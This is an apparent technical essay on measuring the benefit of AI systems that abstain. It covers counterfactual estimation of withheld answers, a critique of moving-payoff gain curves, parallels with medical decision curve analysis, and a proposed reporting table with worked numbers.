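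The theory covers questions with two possible answers and no errors in the training labels. In a simple case, the answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off and "no" below it. After $n$ examples, the system is unsure about a new point only if it falls between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". The chance of that is at most $2/(n+1)$, because the new point must be one of the two nearest the cut-off among $n+1$ points. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and $K$ for a wrong answer, the average penalty is at most $2/(n+1)$ for abstaining when unsure and $K/(n+1)$ for guessing by coin flip. With 99 examples and a target of 0.9, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.10.

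Jiang proves that this pattern is the best case. For targets up to 0.5, the option to abstain doesn't lower the worst-case expected cost. For higher targets, it lowers that cost by a factor of at most $K/2$, which is 2 at a target of 0.75 and 5 at 0.9. Some kinds of rule gain much less, such as intervals, where the answer is "yes" only between two unknown points. For these, the factor stays below a constant as the target rises, if there are enough examples. A system that has seen only "no" can't rule out a short "yes" interval between any two of its examples, so it would have to abstain almost everywhere to be safe.

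The result doesn't apply directly to language models, which learn from noisy data and answer open-ended questions. But it shows that a stricter confidence target can require more training data even when the system is allowed to abstain.

### Answers nobody sees

Once a system is in use, nobody sees the answers it would have given on the cases where it abstained. Its selective accuracy can still be measured if someone grades the answers it gives, but $J(0)$ and the gain over never abstaining cannot.

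*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats the answers a system withholds when it abstains as missing data. It defines a system's counterfactual score as the average score it would get if it couldn't abstain. With right-or-wrong scoring, this is $J(0)$. In one example, a company offers a free image classifier that abstains on some images and a paid version that answers all of them. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how accurate the paid one is.

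Two conditions make the score possible to estimate:

- **The recorded inputs explain the abstentions.** Among cases with the same recorded input, whether the system abstains must be unrelated to whether its answer would be right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds if the test cases are independent of the training data, because the system can't see the right answer when it decides.
- **Every kind of case has some chance of an answer.** For each input, the probability of answering must be above some fixed positive number.

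The proof of the first condition assumes that the input determines the prediction. A language model that samples its answers breaks this assumption if it abstains based on the text it has written, because two attempts at the same question can differ in both quality and confidence. The record then has to include the text as well as the question.

Their estimator combines a prediction of each answer's score with a correction from the answers people did see:

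$$\hat{J}(0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{A_i}{\hat p(x_i)}\big(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat\mu(x_i)$ is the predicted score on input $x_i$, $\hat p(x_i)$ is the estimated chance that the system answers it, $A_i$ is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it abstained, and $y_i$ is the answer's score. Each answered case also represents similar cases on which the system abstained, so a case with a one-in-ten chance of being answered counts ten times in the correction.

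Suppose a system answers all 600 easy cases and gets 540 right. It answers each of 400 hard cases with probability 0.1, which gives 40 answers, of which 20 are right. Its selective accuracy is 560/640, or 0.875. If it answered all 1,000 cases, it would get about 200 of the hard ones right, so its accuracy would be about 0.74.

The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it gives the right result if either the predictions or the answering probabilities are right. If the prediction for hard cases is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the predicted total is 320 right answers, but the 40 answers seen include only 20 right ones instead of the predicted 32. Dividing the difference of −12 by the answering probability of 0.1 gives −120, which brings the total back to 200. If the prediction is right but the estimated answering probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the correction is zero and the total is again 200.

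Choe and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator in a simulation with two classifiers that would be 86% and 74% accurate without abstaining. Their selective accuracies were 86% and 81%, a difference of 5 points instead of 12. With 2,000 cases and flexible models for the predictions and the probabilities, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference the intended 5% of the time. Intervals from the predictions alone missed it 64–91% of the time. Intervals from weighting without predictions missed it 3–14% of the time and were about twice as wide. When simple linear models estimated both the predictions and the probabilities, the doubly robust intervals always missed the true difference because both models were wrong.

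### Answering a random few

A system with a fixed threshold violates the second condition because it never answers below the threshold, so the data are consistent with any accuracy on those cases. In the ten-question example, the system abstains on four questions and gets 0.435 right answers per question, averaged over all ten. Answering the other four could add anything from 0 to 0.4, so $J(0)$ lies between 0.435 and 0.835. If each abstention earns 0.4, the gain over never abstaining is between −0.24 and +0.16. The true gain is 0.08, but these data are not enough to tell whether it is positive.

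Choe and colleagues also compared two classifiers with fixed thresholds on CIFAR-100 photographs. They explain that the estimate was right because the classifiers abstained on similar images and would have scored similarly on them.

They propose that the system reveal its hidden answer on a random share of its abstentions, and that regulators require this of companies that sell abstaining classifiers, with the share agreed in advance. One reason is that abstaining can make a safety record look better than it is. They cite a 2022 US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which found 16 crashes in which the software had handed control back to the driver in the last seconds.

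Suppose a system like the one in the ten-question example handles 10,000 cases, abstains on 4,000, and reveals its answers on a random 5% of those. If 40 of these 200 answers are right, the estimated accuracy on the abstained cases is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.028. The gain is then

$$\alpha\,(r - 0.20) = 0.4 \times (0.4 - 0.20) = 0.08$$

with a standard error of 0.011. The 95% confidence interval, about 0.06 to 0.10, replaces the range from −0.24 to 0.16.

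If the system's answers replace the fallback on those 200 cases, the expected loss is 200 × 0.2 = 40 points, or 0.004 per case. The system can avoid this loss by storing its answers while the fallback still handles the cases. The only extra work is then computing and marking the answers. If a person's decision is used as the mark, that person's errors carry over into the estimate.

If a system abstains by stopping partway through an answer, the model has to finish a random sample of the answers that the rule would have stopped. This uses some of the tokens that stopping early would save, but it gives an estimate of how many of the abandoned answers would have been right.

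## How should gains over never abstaining be reported across abstention rates?

Plotting the gain over never abstaining requires an abstention payoff at every abstention rate. The simplest choice is to fix one payoff in advance for the whole curve. Davidov and colleagues let the payoff vary with the abstention rate, and reported that the gain grows as the system abstains more. Medical statisticians have plotted results against a similarly varying payoff since 2006, and have argued at length about what can be concluded from such plots.

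### How the payoff came to move

Davidov and colleagues didn't use each threshold as the payoff because the system's estimates were miscalibrated, so a threshold of 0.4 didn't correspond to a true chance of 0.4. With thresholds as payoffs, two methods with identical selective accuracy could have earned different rewards just because one had inflated scores.

So they inferred the payoff from the outcomes. For each abstention rate $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.98, they did the following:

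1. Set the threshold so that the system abstains on exactly that share of the cases.
2. Take the abstained cases, and pair each one's estimate at the moment of stopping with whether the full answer was right.
3. Fit isotonic regression to these pairs and read off the success rate at the threshold.
4. Use that success rate as the payoff $\hat r$, and compute

$$\hat J(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat S(\alpha) + \alpha\,\hat r(\alpha)$$

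They fitted a separate curve at each abstention rate so, as they point out, the inferred payoff need not rise steadily. For methods that decide whether to abstain based on the prompt, they fitted a single curve to all the cases.

One of the resulting plots shows reward against the inferred payoff, with reference lines for never abstaining and always abstaining. Another, the rising curve they cite to support their linear bound, shows the gain over never abstaining against the abstention rate.

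### Why the gain rises

In the ten-question example, suppose the payoff at each rate is the success probability of the last question the system abstained on.

| Abstention rate | Payoff | Total reward | Reward for always abstaining | Gain over never abstaining | Gain over the best constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
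| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.615 | 0.45 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.755 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.055 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.390 | 0.005 |

Total reward rises from 0.515 to a maximum of 0.905 at an abstention rate of 0.9. With a fixed payoff of 0.4 for abstaining, it would peak at a rate of 0.4. At a rate of 0.9, a system that answered nothing would earn 0.90, so the confidence score adds almost nothing to the maximum.

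When the abstention rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the payoff for each abstention rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Each of the seven questions the system had already skipped therefore earns 0.20 more, or 1.4 points in all, while the two newly skipped questions add 0.1 in total. Nearly all of the increase comes from the higher payoff for abstentions the system was already making.

If the score is calibrated and each case gets one decision, the gain can't fall as the abstention rate rises, because the slope of reward under this moving payoff, derived earlier, is never negative.

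A rising curve shows that the score has some ranking ability. If the system in the example had a score with no ranking ability, calibration would give every question the same success rate of 0.515, the payoff would never change, and the gain would stay at zero. But the curve can rise with any nonzero amount of ranking ability, and it can rise even if the system loses reward at the payoff its users care about.

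The rise is also weak evidence for the linear bound, because only a gain above the bound could contradict it. In the ten-question example, doubling the abstention rate from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the gain from 0.06 to 0.31, which is far from linear.

### The same results at a fixed payoff

The published accuracies are enough to calculate the gain at a fixed payoff $r$ for abstaining. At an abstention rate $\alpha$, the gain is $\alpha r + (1-\alpha)S(\alpha) - S(0)$. Here is the gain if an abstention is worth half a right answer ($r = 0.5$).

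| Problems and model | Abstention rate | Accuracy without abstention | Selective accuracy | Total reward | Gain over never abstaining | Gain over the best constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.975 | 0.64 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.990 | 0.65 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
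| OlympiadBench, Phi-3 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.51 | +0.35 | +0.01 |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.54 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

On the grade-school problems, the gain falls steeply as the system abstains more, which is the opposite of the published trend. Phi-3 gets 87% of these problems right, so heavy abstention mostly discards right answers. On the competition problems, Phi-3 gains 0.35 over never abstaining, but always abstaining would gain 0.34.

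Davidov and colleagues also plot the share of abstained cases that the model would have got wrong, next to the share for random abstention. If the first share is $w$, the gain at any fixed payoff $r$ is $\alpha(r + w - 1)$, so a reader can calculate the gain from the plot without inferring a payoff. For Phi-3 on GSM8K at a rate of 0.7, the accuracies above imply that $w$ is about 0.175, compared with 0.13 for random abstention. The system chooses better than chance, but more than 80% of the answers it withholds would have been right. Abstaining at this rate beats never abstaining only if the payoff for an abstention is more than about 0.825.

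### A gain that can't be negative

The method of inferring the payoff also has a problem, because the estimated gain over never abstaining can't be negative, however bad the score is. The gain is the payoff minus the average accuracy on the abstained cases, multiplied by $\alpha$. The value that isotonic regression gives at the top end of its data is the highest success rate among any group of top-scoring cases. All the abstained cases together are one such group, so the inferred payoff is never below their average accuracy. This holds if the fit uses the same outcomes as the reward estimate, as the description of the method suggests.

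Suppose a system abstains on five cases, would have been right on two, and has scores that carry no information about which two. In four of the ten equally likely orders of right and wrong answers, a right answer has the top score, and the inferred payoff is exactly 1. In the other six, it lies between 0.40 and 0.67. The average over all ten is 0.70, though the true success rate is 0.4 for every case. A larger test set doesn't fix this, because a single right answer at the top always gives a payoff of 1.

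Davidov and colleagues exclude points with an inferred payoff of 1, which they describe as an artefact of finite data at high thresholds. In principle the artefact can occur at any abstention rate, with a probability roughly equal to the true chance of success at the threshold. On easy problems, where that chance is high at most rates, excluding these points could remove many of them and leave only those where the last abstained answer happened to be wrong. Readers need to know how many points the paper excludes and at which rates.

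The plot of reward against inferred payoff is less affected by these problems. For any $\hat r$, $\alpha \hat r + (1-\alpha)S$ is the reward from using this threshold if an abstention were worth $\hat r$. The threshold may not be the best one for that payoff, but this can only make the method look worse than it could be. It is therefore fair to compare two methods at the same inferred payoff. The system beat every baseline in that comparison, which is better evidence for the method than the rising gain.

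The shaded bands on these plots show one standard deviation across five retrainings of the probe. All five probes are tested on the same questions, from a single fixed split of the data, so the bands show how much the result depends on the random seed. They leave out the sampling error from the limited number of test questions, and this error is large at high abstention rates.

### Decision curves in medicine

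Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to judge whether a model that predicts disease would improve treatment. It starts from the threshold probability $t$, the lowest risk at which a doctor and patient would choose to intervene. This threshold implies how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary intervention. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. These weights are typically subjective and vary among clinicians and patients (*Decision curve analysis revisited*).

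The threshold does two jobs. It determines which patients the model recommends for treatment, and it sets the penalty for treating someone who is healthy. With $n$ patients, the net benefit is

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}$$

A decision curve plots net benefit against $t$, beside a line for treating everyone and one for treating no one, which is always zero.

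Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have the dangerous kind. A second test finds 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, the second test has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0. At a threshold of 5%, the test's net benefit is 0.035 and that of biopsying everyone is 0.053, so a patient who is very worried about cancer would do better to go straight to the biopsy.

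The same formula applies to abstention if answering counts as treating, a right answer as a true positive and a wrong answer as a false positive. Always abstaining then corresponds to treating no one, and net benefit equals the penalised score from earlier, $(J - r)/(1 - r)$.

The plot of reward against inferred payoff is therefore a decision curve on a different scale. The scale matters a lot when someone compares points along the curve, as the ten questions show.

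| Payoff, or threshold | Questions answered | Total reward | Net benefit | Net benefit of never abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.535 | 0.419 | 0.394 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.595 | 0.325 | 0.192 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.695 | 0.238 | −0.213 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.790 | 0.160 | −0.940 |

The system makes the same decisions on both scales, but its total reward rises down the table while its net benefit falls. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the scale and is not a property of the system. Within each row, the three policies rank in the same order on both scales.

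### What decision curves can't do

Some researchers have used a decision curve to choose the threshold, for example by recommending treatment in the range where the model does best. Vickers and colleagues call this a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, explain that it can't work because the curve can be drawn from predicted risks and outcomes alone, and these contain no information about the benefits and harms of the treatment. They add that decision curves usually slope downwards, so choosing the highest point gives a threshold that is too low. On the total reward scale, the same mistake would give a payoff that is too high.

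*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares net benefit with the Brier curve. Net benefit holds the value of a true positive at 1 and increases the penalty for a false positive with the threshold. The Brier curve plots a loss in which the penalties for false positives and false negatives always add up to the same total. Both measures pick the same model at any one threshold, but values of either measure can be compared or averaged across thresholds only if its assumptions about benefits and penalties hold. In prostate biopsy, for example, older patients have a higher threshold because they have fewer years to gain and a higher risk of complications. Both penalties therefore vary between patients, and no general rule makes their sum constant.

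Total reward rests on the same assumption as the Brier curve, that the loss from withholding a right answer ($1-r$) and the loss from giving a wrong one instead of abstaining ($r$) always add up to 1. This suits a case where the fallback improves while the value of the system's own answers stays the same. Total reward then rises with the abstention payoff $r$, but the increase comes from the fallback.

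A related criticism is that a summary can include unrealistic payoffs. *Decision curve analysis* papers often show only plausible thresholds, such as those up to 20% for prostate biopsy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) discusses Assel and colleagues' argument that the Brier score is a poor guide in medicine because it covers thresholds nobody would use. The paper proposes averaging over only the relevant interval, for example from 5% to 20%. Someone who needs a single number for an abstaining system could likewise take a weighted average over a stated range of payoffs.

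Kerr and colleagues also stress that a decision curve assumes the same benefit and harm for every patient. In their example, two risk models have nearly identical curves for a population made up of two groups, one with a threshold of 0.4 and the other with a threshold of 0.6. The second model's population curve gives a net benefit of 0.196 at 0.4 and 0.134 at 0.6, but its net benefit within the corresponding groups is 0.143 and 0.191. The first model's net benefit within the same groups is 0.202 and 0.140, so it is clearly better for the group with the 0.4 threshold and clearly worse for the other. Similarly, an abstaining system whose fallback is good at some kinds of question and poor at others needs a separate curve for each kind.

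Miscalibration lowers the curve too. If a model doubles every risk, patients it puts at between 6% and 12% really have risks of 3% to 6%. At a threshold of 6% they would all be treated, and the treatment would harm them on average. Millard and colleagues suggest drawing an upper envelope beside the curve to show the best net benefit that any cut-off on the model's scores achieves at each threshold. The gap between the envelope and the curve is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. In the ten-question example with squared scores and a payoff of 0.5, the system abstains on seven questions and earns 0.615, while the best cut-off earns 0.640, so the gap is 0.025. The envelope is somewhat too high on a small test set, because the best cut-off is chosen using the marks from that same test set.

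### A reporting table

A report on an abstaining system can avoid most of these problems by fixing the payoff for abstaining before looking at the results. Vickers and colleagues recommend starting from the harms, which for abstention would mean asking how many right answers it is worth losing to prevent one wrong answer. If it is worth losing at most two right answers to prevent three wrong ones, the payoff is 0.4. Where people disagree, the report can show separate curves for several payoffs.

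This example has 1,000 test questions, 100 like each of the ten. The main payoff is 0.4, and the alternatives are 0.2 and 0.6. Gains are relative to never abstaining unless the column heading gives another comparison.

| Abstention rate | Answered (wrong) | Selective accuracy | Gain, payoff 0.2 | Gain, payoff 0.4 (95% interval) | Gain of random abstention, payoff 0.4 | Gain, payoff 0.6 | Gain over always abstaining, payoff 0.6 |
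|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 (485) | 0.515 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.085 |
| 0.2 | 800 (305) | 0.619 | +0.020 | +0.060 (0.049 to 0.071) | −0.023 | +0.100 | +0.015 |
| 0.4 | 600 (165) | 0.725 | 0 | +0.080 (0.063 to 0.097) | −0.046 | +0.160 | +0.075 |
| 0.6 | 400 (65) | 0.838 | −0.060 | +0.060 (0.038 to 0.082) | −0.069 | +0.180 | +0.095 |
| 0.8 | 200 (15) | 0.925 | −0.170 | −0.010 (−0.037 to 0.017) | −0.092 | +0.150 | +0.065 |
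| 1 | 0 | undefined | −0.315 | −0.115 (−0.146 to −0.084) | −0.115 | +0.085 | 0 |

The first row is the policy of never abstaining and the last is the policy of always abstaining. Never abstaining is the better of the two until the payoff for abstaining passes 0.515, the accuracy without abstention. At payoffs of 0.2 and 0.4, the gain over never abstaining is therefore also the gain over the best constant policy. At 0.6, always abstaining is the best constant policy, so the last column is the one to judge the system by. Readers can calculate the gain at other payoffs from the first three columns.

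The table includes the number of answers because selective accuracy is less certain when there are few. Dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of cases gives the share that Traub and colleagues average in AUGRC.

Comparing a system with random abstention at the same rate shows how much of its gain comes from choosing the right cases. Random abstention's average gain is $\alpha$ times the amount by which the payoff exceeds the accuracy without abstention, so it can be calculated without simulation. The difference between the system's gain and the random one doesn't depend on the payoff. At an abstention rate of 0.4, the difference is 0.126 at every payoff. At a rate of 0.9, where the moving payoff produced a gain of 0.39, the difference is only about 0.04.

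The intervals are paired, so they compare the two policies on the same questions. Each question contributes the payoff minus 1 if the system withheld a right answer, the payoff itself if it withheld a wrong one, and 0 if it answered. The average of these contributions is the gain, and their spread gives the interval. At an abstention rate of 0.4, the interval is ±0.017. Treating the two rewards as if they came from separate sets of questions would give ±0.039. If the model makes several attempts at each question, the unit of analysis has to be the question, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The report should also give the variation across retrainings separately.

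Vickers and colleagues give confidence intervals less weight. They compare choosing between two models to choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. A person in a hurry should take the faster one whether or not the difference is statistically significant. This is reasonable when both options are available and cost the same, but an abstaining system also has to earn back the cost of building it. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help to decide whether more research is needed. For a test that is itself a burden, they suggest subtracting its harm from the net benefit. A report on a system that monitors every token could subtract the computing costs in the same way.

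The threshold for each row should be set on held-out cases, and the table should list the abstention rate the system reached on the test questions. In their reward plots, Davidov and colleagues set each threshold on the same cases they evaluated. This probably does little harm, because finding a quantile of the scores doesn't use the marks, but inferring the payoff does. In each round of their study of cervical cells, Albzour and Lam set aside 15% of the training images to calibrate the model's probabilities, and they computed every reported measure on images used for neither training nor calibration. The averaged models answered 72.8% of images without error, but that figure was chosen using the test images themselves, as the point just before the first mistake.
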